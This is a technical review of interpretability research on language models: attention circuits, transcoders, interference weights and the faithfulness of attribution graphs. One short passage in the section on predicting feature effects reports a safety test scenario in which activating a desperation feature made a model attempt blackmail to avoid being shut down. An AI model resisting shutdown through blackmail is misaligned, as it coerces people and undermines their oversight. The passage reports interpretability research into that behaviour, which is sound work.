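The source feature $s$ and target feature $t$ have activations $a_s$ and $a_t$, and $\alpha^{h}_{t,s}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to the source's position from the target's position. Each term is a head loading, the amount that one head contributes to the edge. A drawback is that influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, unlike influence between transcoder features, so edges through the MLPs may apply only to the prompt being studied.

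For the Sally prompt, the head loadings pointed to a small set of heads that moved "Sally" to the end of the text. Their attention scores were higher for names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already acted at the first "Sally". In these heads, first-name features in the query interacted with key features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", and the heads copied onto the name the information that the previous word was "Aunt". The first set of heads could then attend from the second "Aunt" to a name already marked as following "Aunt".

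The researchers tested the account by reducing the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only in the keys of the selected heads, so the OV part could still copy "Sally". But the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts, so the change must have worked by altering where the heads attended. The researchers had to edit roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensated for the ones they changed. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits to produce the same effect.

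The method also partly explains how the model finds opposites, which the earlier graphs did not. In the French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", a limited set of heads carried the edges from "small" features to "large" features. Reducing the "opposite" features in these heads' queries made the model output "petit" or French synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Reducing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

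For the question about World War II, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the main interaction as one between a query feature marking that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question and a key feature for "correct answer". A constant term also drew the heads towards correct answers in any context. Kamath and colleagues reduced the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or C, and report that these experiments validated the mechanism.

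This explains how the model picks the option it has marked as correct, but only partly explains how it marks 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but error nodes obscure the rest of the computation.

### Checking whether two things match

The most surprising results came from yes-or-no questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model works out "yellow" and compares it with the color in the question.

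"Yes" came from a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" came from a feature for discordant statements. Both received strong input from features on the word "banana", but different attention heads carried it, and the inputs themselves didn't differ in a way that explained the opposite answers. "Concordance heads" attended to "banana" when the color fitted, and "discordance heads" did so when it didn't. In the concordance heads, the pair yellow and banana raised the attention score and the pair red and banana lowered it, while in the discordance heads the signs were reversed.

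Attention can easily check whether two properties match, such as a fruit and its color. This is hard for a feature that adds separate contributions from each property. If it accepted both yellow bananas and red strawberries, it would also accept at least one wrong pair. A one-step "sum is 5" feature has the same problem. Attention uses a product, which can have a positive weight for each correct pair and a negative one for each wrong pair.

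The interventions support this account. Kamath and colleagues reduced one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature in the queries of these heads on the yellow prompt. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more. Even moderate interventions changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. They suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different property, so one clear mismatch is enough for a "No", but they haven't tested this directly.

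The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When the model judges whether 18+5=23, features at "23" that represent numbers separated by intervals of 5 interact with the feature for "5". This interaction raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads'. Replacing the 5 with a 6 reverses these effects. Here too, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum.

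### What the list of pairs leaves out

A high score doesn't guarantee attention, because softmax sets each position's weight relative to the scores of the others. Suppose "Sue" has its invented score of 4.3 and the only other position has a score of 2.3. "Sue" then gets 88 per cent of the attention, but it would get 23 per cent if its score alone fell to 1.1. A pair of features that added 3.0 to both scores wouldn't change the weights, even though it would appear near the top of the list for "Sue". Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for every position, including negative contributions, but they have to look through them by hand to find out why the model didn't attend elsewhere.

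The number of pairs is also a problem, since a hundred active features at each of two positions give a single head 10,000 pairs. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, reduce the complexity by splitting the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable, low-dimensional components. Word order is a further complication because many models encode position inside the attention calculation and not in the residual stream, so the features may not show why a head attends to the most recent of several names.

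A key feature may itself have arrived through attention. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seems to attend to things that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one of the five was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city.

In a passage about a trip to Zambia, however, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from the "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambia features at that position. The pathway therefore had two attention steps, which could not have been inferred from the words alone. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention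 from 0.87 to 0.08. The median was 0.27 with other African countries, so the mismatch between countries explains some of the attention to "a", but apparently not all of it.

### Replacing attention with sparse units

Attention heads may be the wrong units to study, just as single neurons often are. One head can have several unrelated functions, and one function may be spread over several heads. Researchers call this attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested for it with multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they allowed each feature only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They treat this as moderate evidence for superposition.

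In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced whole attention layers with a tool called Lorsa, which works like a transcoder but can take input from earlier positions. An attention layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads, while its Lorsa replacement has about 32,000 units, but only 128 are active at each token. Each unit writes in a single direction, so it can move only one kind of information.

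The units are about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In 24 comparisons by automated scoring, they did better in six and worse in three, with no significant difference in the rest. On the prompt "36+62=", three units move information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. An ordinary attribution graph would have included this transfer in its edges without showing the separate steps.

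About a quarter of the units combined contributions from several of the original heads. But a tool could produce such units even if the model didn't divide its computation that way, and Luger and colleagues say they still have no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model.

Researchers can now include such units in an attribution graph. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can generate graphs of Qwen3-1.7B with both transcoder features and Lorsa units, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. For each attention unit, the site lists the features and pairs of features that contribute most to its attention. A reader of the Dallas graph can therefore see attention as a separate step and investigate why it happened.

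However, the answer describes Lorsa, the replacement, rather than the original attention heads. Lorsa learns its own queries and keys, which don't simply copy those of the original heads, so a unit could move the right information for a different reason. Groups of units also had to share the same queries and keys, which makes it less certain that each unit can be understood separately. Most of the units that He and colleagues trained were never active.

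Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead. They added a gate to every connection between two positions and trained the model to keep as few gates open as possible while still predicting text nearly as well. GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its connections, and its prediction loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44 per cent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Dozens of heads can contribute to one edge in an ordinary attribution graph. Far fewer did after this training, so the researchers could identify which heads contributed to an edge. However, the resulting graphs describe the retrained model, which may reach the same answers in a simpler way than the original.

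Other methods stay closer to the original weights. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces circuits using the original model's activations and QK matrices, without a replacement model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites a model's attention weights in terms of sparse units and tests pairs of query and key units. In the clearest case, on the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked", removing one query unit shifted a head's attention sharply to the first token and changed one attention weight by 0.775. The researchers chose this case from 2,160 combinations of prompts, heads and pairs, so it shows that a single unit can control where a head attends, but not that most units do.

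## Whether a connection holds across prompts and models

On the Dallas prompt, Texas features activate features that promote "Austin". The Texas features may not have this effect in an article about cattle ranching, and another model may reach the same answer in a different way. An attribution graph describes how a model processes a single prompt, and most of the interventions that support these graphs used one prompt or a few similar ones.

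### The part of a connection that stays fixed

Part of the connection between two transcoder features is the same on every prompt. In Dunefsky and colleagues' formula for two features at the same token position, only the upstream feature's activation varies. The virtual weight, which is the inner product of the upstream feature's decoder vector and the downstream feature's encoder vector, is fixed. (For a cross-layer feature, researchers first add up the decoder vectors that take effect before the downstream feature.) If the decoder vectors add up to (2, 1, 0) and the encoder vector is (1, −1, 3), the virtual weight is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. If we ignore normalisation, each unit of the upstream feature's activation then raises the downstream feature's pre-activation by 1 on any prompt.

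The virtual weights between all pairs of features would, in principle, form a map of the whole model that doesn't depend on any prompt, but the map is hard to read. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

### Large weights that do nothing useful

Because of superposition, the features' vectors can't all be at right angles. Suppose a model fits three features into two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, and each feature's encoder and decoder vectors have length 1 and point the same way. Every pair of features then has a virtual weight of −0.5. If two of the features represent chess and tax law and are never active on the same text, the virtual weight between them is interference between weights and has no effect on the model's behaviour.

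Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied interference in small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then recover them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so connections between different features are interference. They trained two such networks from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. They describe the work as very preliminary.

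*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found the same problem in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs, so training can't set all the virtual weights independently.

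The researchers measured each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's output, and whether removing it makes predictions better or worse on average. Useful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text promoted Chinese characters, as expected, but those of a feature for the ends of French words promoted tokens in Arabic script. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the weights raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.1. The useful weights still seemed to outnumber the original model's parameters, so removing interference would not by itself make the map small enough to read.

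### Weighting a connection by how it is used

One way to reduce interference is to study only features that are active on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, keeping features that were active on at least 10 of their 10,000 problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For text in general, they proposed weighting each connection by how often and how strongly its two features are active together. They called the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

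$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{s\to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\;V_{s\to t}$$

Here $V_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight from the source feature $s$ to the target feature $t$, $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many token positions. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation at each position.

In this invented example, the target promotes the names of games. The chess feature has a virtual weight of 0.5 to it, and the tax-law feature has a virtual weight of 2.0.

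| Token position | Game-name activation | Chess activation | Tax-law activation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The target's average activation is 8 ÷ 4 = 2. The average product of the chess and game-name activations is (12 + 4) ÷ 4 = 4, so the fraction for chess is 4 ÷ 2 = 2.0 and its TWERA is 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0. For tax law, the average product is 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2, so the fraction is 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1 and the TWERA is 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2. The chess feature therefore has the higher TWERA, even though the tax-law feature's virtual weight is four times as large.

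The same calculation can also give a high score to a connection that hardly matters. Suppose a feature for English text has an activation of 50 at all four positions and a virtual weight of only 0.03. Its TWERA is 50 × 0.03 = 1.5, higher than that of chess. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values, so besides removing interference, the measure depends heavily on which features are active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that this makes the results depend on the dataset. A connection used only in legal contracts, for example, could get a score of zero if the dataset contained no contracts.

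TWERA also handles inhibition badly. A feature active only at position 4, with a virtual weight of −3.0, might keep the game-name feature at zero there. Its TWERA would still be zero, because the two features are never active together. The measure also leaves out influence that attention carries between positions. On the Dallas prompt, it therefore excludes the direct influence of features at "Dallas" on features at the last position, where the model produces "Austin".

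Some evidence suggests that TWERA is still a useful filter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that, in the one-layer model, TWERA gave results similar to the more direct measure of effectiveness. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) is less favourable. It tested several methods on a toy model of interference by keeping only the highest-ranked weights and measuring the loss, which also captures how weights interact when many are removed at once. Its own method, which learns the ranking, did best and achieved a lower loss than the intact model. TWERA was among the methods that did worse, but the comparison did not include a language model.

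### Predicting which feature will change an answer

If TWERA identifies real connections, it should help researchers predict what happens when they suppress a feature. Anthropic tested this in May 2026 with the prompt "What is the color of grass?" Two middle-layer features were active on the same token of the prompt. Both were also active in text about the colour green, especially code, and directly promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change it.

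The feature that changed the answer had its strongest downstream connections, measured by TWERA, to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". The other feature was most strongly connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the strings of digits and letters that computers use to specify colours. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hexadecimal value of green. Suppressing the second feature now changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue), so this feature did have an effect, but only when the prompt required a colour code.

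Anthropic used TWERA to find the downstream features in a preliminary test on ten sets of lookalike features. Adding the downstream features to the standard descriptions improved Claude Opus 4.7's normalised rank from 0.446 to 0.355, which is still far from reliable prediction.

The researchers also tried the approach on a safety test. In an invented scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Among several similar features related to desperation, one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. Only the first made the model attempt blackmail when activated. The researchers do not report how often predictions based on a feature's connections fail.

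### Whether a feature has the same effect everywhere

The colour-code feature changed one answer but not another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of variation across thousands of features in Gemma 2 2B. They used three types of SAE on the residual stream after layer 12, each with about 65,000 features. For each chosen feature, they took up to 64 contexts where it was active and ran the rest of the model twice on each, once from the SAE's full reconstruction and once from the same reconstruction without the feature. The difference between the two runs gives the change in the score of every possible next token.

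If a feature always has the same kind of effect, these lists should point in the same direction. Hoang and colleagues measured this with the average similarity between every pair of contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne k}\frac{\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}_k}{\|\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i\|\,\|\boldsymbol{\Delta}_k\|}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i$ is the list of changes in context $i$, and $n$ is the number of contexts. A value near 1 means that the words whose scores rise when the feature is removed, and those whose scores fall, are consistent across contexts. When the value was low, they checked for other patterns, such as effects that vary between only a few directions.

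They expected the answer to depend on a feature's role. Some features represent concepts, such as the country that a city belongs to. Others seem to support a function whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying whichever word followed a phrase earlier. For concepts, the researchers searched for features that could change which country the model associated with a city without changing other facts about the city. For functions, they used four tasks: copying words, applying labels defined in the prompt, following rules about made-up categories, and translating words. They treated translation as a mixed case because it also requires knowledge of particular words. They kept features that were active on at least 90 per cent of a task's examples and across nearly all versions of its prompt.

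The function features mattered. For example, removing nine of them from one SAE during the labelling task reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine similarly active features instead left accuracy at 93.6 per cent on average. But function features and concept features did not usually have a consistent effect on the output. The table combines the results for all three SAEs and includes only concept features with at least eight usable contexts. A function feature selected for two tasks counts twice.

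| Effect across contexts | Concept features | Function features |
|---|---:|---:|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| Some structure in a few dimensions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Other defined patterns | 26 | 0 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern that the method could define | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

About 19 per cent of the concept features had effects with some low-dimensional structure, compared with about 1 per cent of the function features. This difference makes sense because a function feature such as copying has to help produce "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, so removing it should affect different words on each prompt.

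Hoang and colleagues measured changes in the output, not in later features, so their study doesn't show that connections between features are unstable. A copying feature could activate the same later feature every time, or direct attention in the same way, while the copied word changed. The study does show that one successful suppression of a feature is poor evidence of how that feature will affect the output elsewhere. It covered only one layer of one small model, and it selected the two types of feature in different ways.

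### Reading a feature's role from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* predicts what features do from the weights and uses text only to check the predictions. Comparing a feature's encoder vector with the model's token embeddings shows which input tokens should activate it. Comparing its decoder vector with the matrix that produces the output scores shows which tokens it should promote. The study calls a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. For output tokens, about 24 per cent of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26 per cent in Gemma 2 9B were semantic, though the exact shares depend on the researchers' choice of cut-offs. Many features that fail the test may still be important to the model's computation.

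To test the predictions, the researchers removed 100 semantic features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time. They compared each with a feature of similar decoder strength that was active at the same position but did not meet the conditions. Depending on the layer and model, the semantic feature had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88 to 100 per cent of the pairs. The median change in the token's score was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

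The weights also predicted which features would strongly affect attention in the next layer. Some were predicted to make their own position attend to a few particular features, and others to attract attention from later positions. The median effect of removing the first kind on the relevant attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of removing comparable features. For the second kind, the median ratio was 9 to 37.

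These large effects show that weights can predict what a feature does without example texts. However, the researchers tested each feature only on the text that activated it most strongly, and its effects can still vary on ordinary text, as Hoang and colleagues found. The study connects features to tokens and to attention in the next layer, but it doesn't test virtual weights between a feature and another in a later layer.

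### Pathways that begin in an image

Researchers have traced pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in open language models such as GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen-3 family. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applies cross-layer transcoders to GPT-2 small as it chooses a number greater than an earlier one, a task whose circuit researchers already knew. Researchers have also used transcoders outside language, on models of cell data in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) and on image models in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026).

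*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, which accepts both images and text. A separate vision network turns each image into 256 tokens, which pass through the language model's 34 layers along with the words. Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each MLP on a mixture of text and images. To interpret a feature active on image tokens, they looked at which images activated it and which areas of those images the vision network attended to.

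Researchers gave a model the words "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars, and again with a picture of Earth. In the Mars run, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the Earth features found in the other run. The later features and the answer both changed to Earth. This experiment has the same form as replacing the Texas features with California features, except that the intermediate features come from a picture.

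Visual and verbal features remained largely separate until about layer 20, where features that represented both a visual appearance and a meaning began to emerge. An image of Mars activated features for a space shuttle, although neither the picture nor the text contained one. When the model received "1+2" as an image, its middle layers contained visual features for the numeral 3, which suggests that the model did part of the sum in visual form.

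When the model was shown a picture of a hand with six fingers, features for hands strongly activated features for "five", while visual features for "6" were no more active than those for unrelated numbers. The model also had features that could count objects in a picture, but they seem to have had less influence here than the association between hands and five. This may explain the common mistake of saying that such a hand has five fingers.

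Yang and colleagues intervened on a version of the model whose MLPs they had replaced with transcoders, so the original model may respond differently. Most of the evidence consists of individual cases that people interpreted by hand. Computing a graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100, and finding what activated its roughly 1,000 features took another 20 H100-hours.

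### The same pathway in different models

The best evidence that a pathway recurs comes from the Dallas question, where replacing Texas features with California ones produces "Sacramento" in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B. Arora and colleagues found a similar Texas group in Llama 3.1 8B using neurons instead of transcoder features, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on one tool. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues found the same general structure in their 18-layer model as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the patterns were clearer in Haiku.

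Other pathways seem to depend on a model's size or design. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found planning features only in the larger Qwen models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* found that in Llama 3.1 8B, features tied to input tokens were concentrated in the early layers and features tied to output tokens in the late ones, while the Gemma 2 models had many of both kinds in both early and late layers. The study attributes this difference to the fact that Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and score output tokens, while Llama learns separate ones.

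Most of these comparisons use groups of features that researchers labelled by hand. The "Texas" groups in two models can contain features that respond to different texts and have different connections. A stricter test would match individual features between models and compare their virtual weights. Olah and colleagues could do this easily in their toy networks because they had defined the features themselves. In language models, the features come from separately trained dictionaries, which may divide the same concept in different ways. None of the studies of the Dallas question or addition took a random sample of pathways from one model and counted how many also occur in another, so it is unknown how typical these two cases are.

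## Whether the traced pathway is the one the model uses

An attribution graph describes the replacement model. When it shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which then activate "say Austin" features, that is strictly a finding about the transcoder that stands in for the language model's MLPs. Researchers usually conclude that the language model works the same way, and their reasoning has three premises:

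1. The replacement model reproduces the language model's internal activity.
2. In the replacement model, group A activates group B, and B activates group C.
3. Suppressing A in the language model changes B, C and the answer as the graph predicts.

The conclusion that the language model gets from A to C through B doesn't quite follow from the three premises, because A might activate B and C separately. So researchers also have to change B, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced the Texas features with California features. With that addition the argument is good, but its strength still depends on its premises.

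### How much the replacement model reproduces

The replacement model exactly matches the original on the prompt under study only because researchers add the reconstruction errors back as constants. Even transcoders with no active features would give an exact match, since these constants would then supply the whole output of every MLP.

Leaving the errors out gives a more informative test. Ameisen and colleagues used this test to get the figure of about 50 per cent matching next tokens for their 18-layer model's largest CLT. They included only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which made the test harder than ordinary text. Errors also build up in such a run, because a small error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and the CLT was not trained on such altered inputs.

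Measured without this build-up, the normalised reconstruction error averaged about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 21.7 per cent, with 235 features active. Most of the best-known pathways come from Haiku, the model that the CLT reconstructs less well.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of an attribution graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without reaching an error node.

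Suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from features and the rest from error nodes, and those features get 80 per cent of their input from the prompt's tokens and the rest from error nodes. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Another step with the same split would lower the replacement score to 0.51.

The real scores show a similar pattern. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). The per-layer graphs tend to have longer paths, and an error node can enter at each extra step.

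Pruning removes more of the explanation. For one acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and the default setting reduced it to 55 nodes with a score of 0.70. The diagrams in published case studies show even fewer nodes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those marking that a prompt is a maths problem.

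Error nodes sometimes hide the whole computation. In one example, the model refused a prompt, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, that asked for malware that searches for passwords. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The CLT probably reconstructed the computation poorly because the prompt was unlike most of its training data. Its average accuracy on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how well it works on unusual inputs.

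### A feature the model doesn't have

Even perfect reconstruction would not be enough, because two different computations can produce the same output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network simple enough to understand completely. The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one, using two neurons per number:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

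A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one particular input, $p$, account for 5 per cent of the training data. It has a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that is active on $p$ and writes all three 1s at once. Its contribution to the output is

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

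where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned constants. The original network does nothing special with $p$. The extra feature appears because the sparsity penalty favours one active feature over three. It needs both conditions, a repeated input and pressure towards sparsity, and Olah found that the product of the two determined how much the transcoder memorised.

The extra feature's output becomes wrong when the input changes. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, and no other feature is active. On $p$, the extra feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 and writes (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first number rises to 1.1, the network returns (1.1, 1, 1), but the feature writes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). A graph for $p$ would therefore wrongly show the second and third outputs depending on the first input.

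Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match how the MLP's outputs respond to small changes, as well as the outputs themselves. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of these rates of change, and the added penalty is

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. Computing both tables in full would take too much computation, so Olah compares their effects on random vectors instead. In the toy network, this removed the memorised feature, although some of the others were still slightly off.

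It is less clear that the remedy would work in a language model. Barely active features with very large weights can make the Jacobians match even when the mechanisms differ. Olah also expects superposition to blur the Jacobian of a real MLP, in which case an exact match might not be desirable. He presents all of this as very preliminary.

A per-layer transcoder can diverge only so far from the model's computation, because it has to reproduce each MLP's output with a single nonlinear step. Olah compares this to two sorting algorithms that must have the same contents in memory after every step, and so are probably the same algorithm. The constraint is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder, because one of its features can supply part of the output of many later MLPs without taking any input from the layers in between.

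### Skipped middle steps

A second toy network shows what can go wrong as a result. Researchers set its weights by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It has four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and it checks whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

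The second layer has one:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Each pair with exactly one true input contributes 1, so $i$ is 1 if both pairs do and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but no second-layer feature was ever active. The first-layer features worked as a lookup table, in which four features were each active for one of the four combinations that make the answer true and wrote that answer directly to the second layer. A graph built from this CLT would show a single step from the inputs to the answer, but the network itself cannot compute the answer without its second-layer neuron. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps.

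The way CLTs are trained seems to reward this. The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use is

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|\mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{dec,i}\|\, a^{\ell}_i\big)$$

where $a^{\ell}_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants, and $\mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{dec,i}$ is all of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four features that each write to one layer have a total length of 4. An early feature that writes everywhere therefore incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of features that does the same work step by step.

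Some readers doubted that the toy example mattered. One objection was that a single layer can compute this function, so a one-step description isn't wrong. The researchers replied that the original network uses two steps, and that a CLT is meant to show how the network solves the task, not just to give the same answers.

Another reader cared about a missing step only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing values other than 1 and −1. Such a case is easy to construct. An entry in the lookup table could be $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, which is 1 when $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false. For $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original network gives $e = 2$ and an answer of 1, but this entry and the three others built the same way all give 0.

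The researchers answered that two methods could give the same answer for every input and still compute it differently, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. This point is the more important one for studying causal pathways, because the aim is to predict what happens when someone changes B. A graph without B can't predict that, even if it gets every answer right.

In real language models there is no known circuit to compare the traced pathway with, so the evidence is indirect. The same researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. The CLT had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, whereas the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all of the CLT features' contribution to the output came from the first two layers, whereas the contribution of the per-layer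 transcoders' features was spread evenly across layers.

The two tools also gave different explanations of how Gemma continues a well-known software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the next word is "sell". The per-layer graph contained one group of features that promotes present-tense verbs and another that promotes forms of "sell". Suppressing the present-tense group changed the prediction to "selling", and had similar effects on a licence the researchers had made up. The CLT graph had no present-tense group and made the continuation look like pure memorisation.

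The verb features clearly affect the model's output, so a graph that leaves them out is probably missing something. But the model could still have mostly memorised the phrase, as the CLT indicates. The explanation based on the sparsity penalty is also unproven. Someone trained CLTs for Qwen-3 with a penalty that adds up the decoder lengths layer by layer, which should remove the advantage, but saw little difference in how active features were distributed.

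The number of steps in a pathway is therefore hard to interpret. For the capital-cities analogy, the average path length was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, even though the model and prompt were the same. Neither figure is necessarily the length of the pathway the model uses. Per-layer transcoders may count one step several times, while a CLT may merge separate steps.

If CLTs do tend to skip steps, the steps they show are more trustworthy than the apparent absence of others. The Texas features appeared in the Dallas graph despite this tendency, but the direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" may be partly a result of it.

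### How far predictions hold through the layers

Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely the replacement model's responses to changes match the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues measured it by making the same change at one token position in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement, with attention frozen in both, and comparing the effects in later layers. Some changes were in random directions, some were in the direction a feature's encoder responds to, and some altered an upstream feature.

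One layer later, the two models had changed in similar ways, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, as expected for two changes of equal size at that similarity. Over further layers, the directions gradually became less similar, and the sizes could become completely different.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes much of the difference in size, because the local replacement model keeps dividing the residual stream by the original normalisation factor even when a change has made the stream larger.

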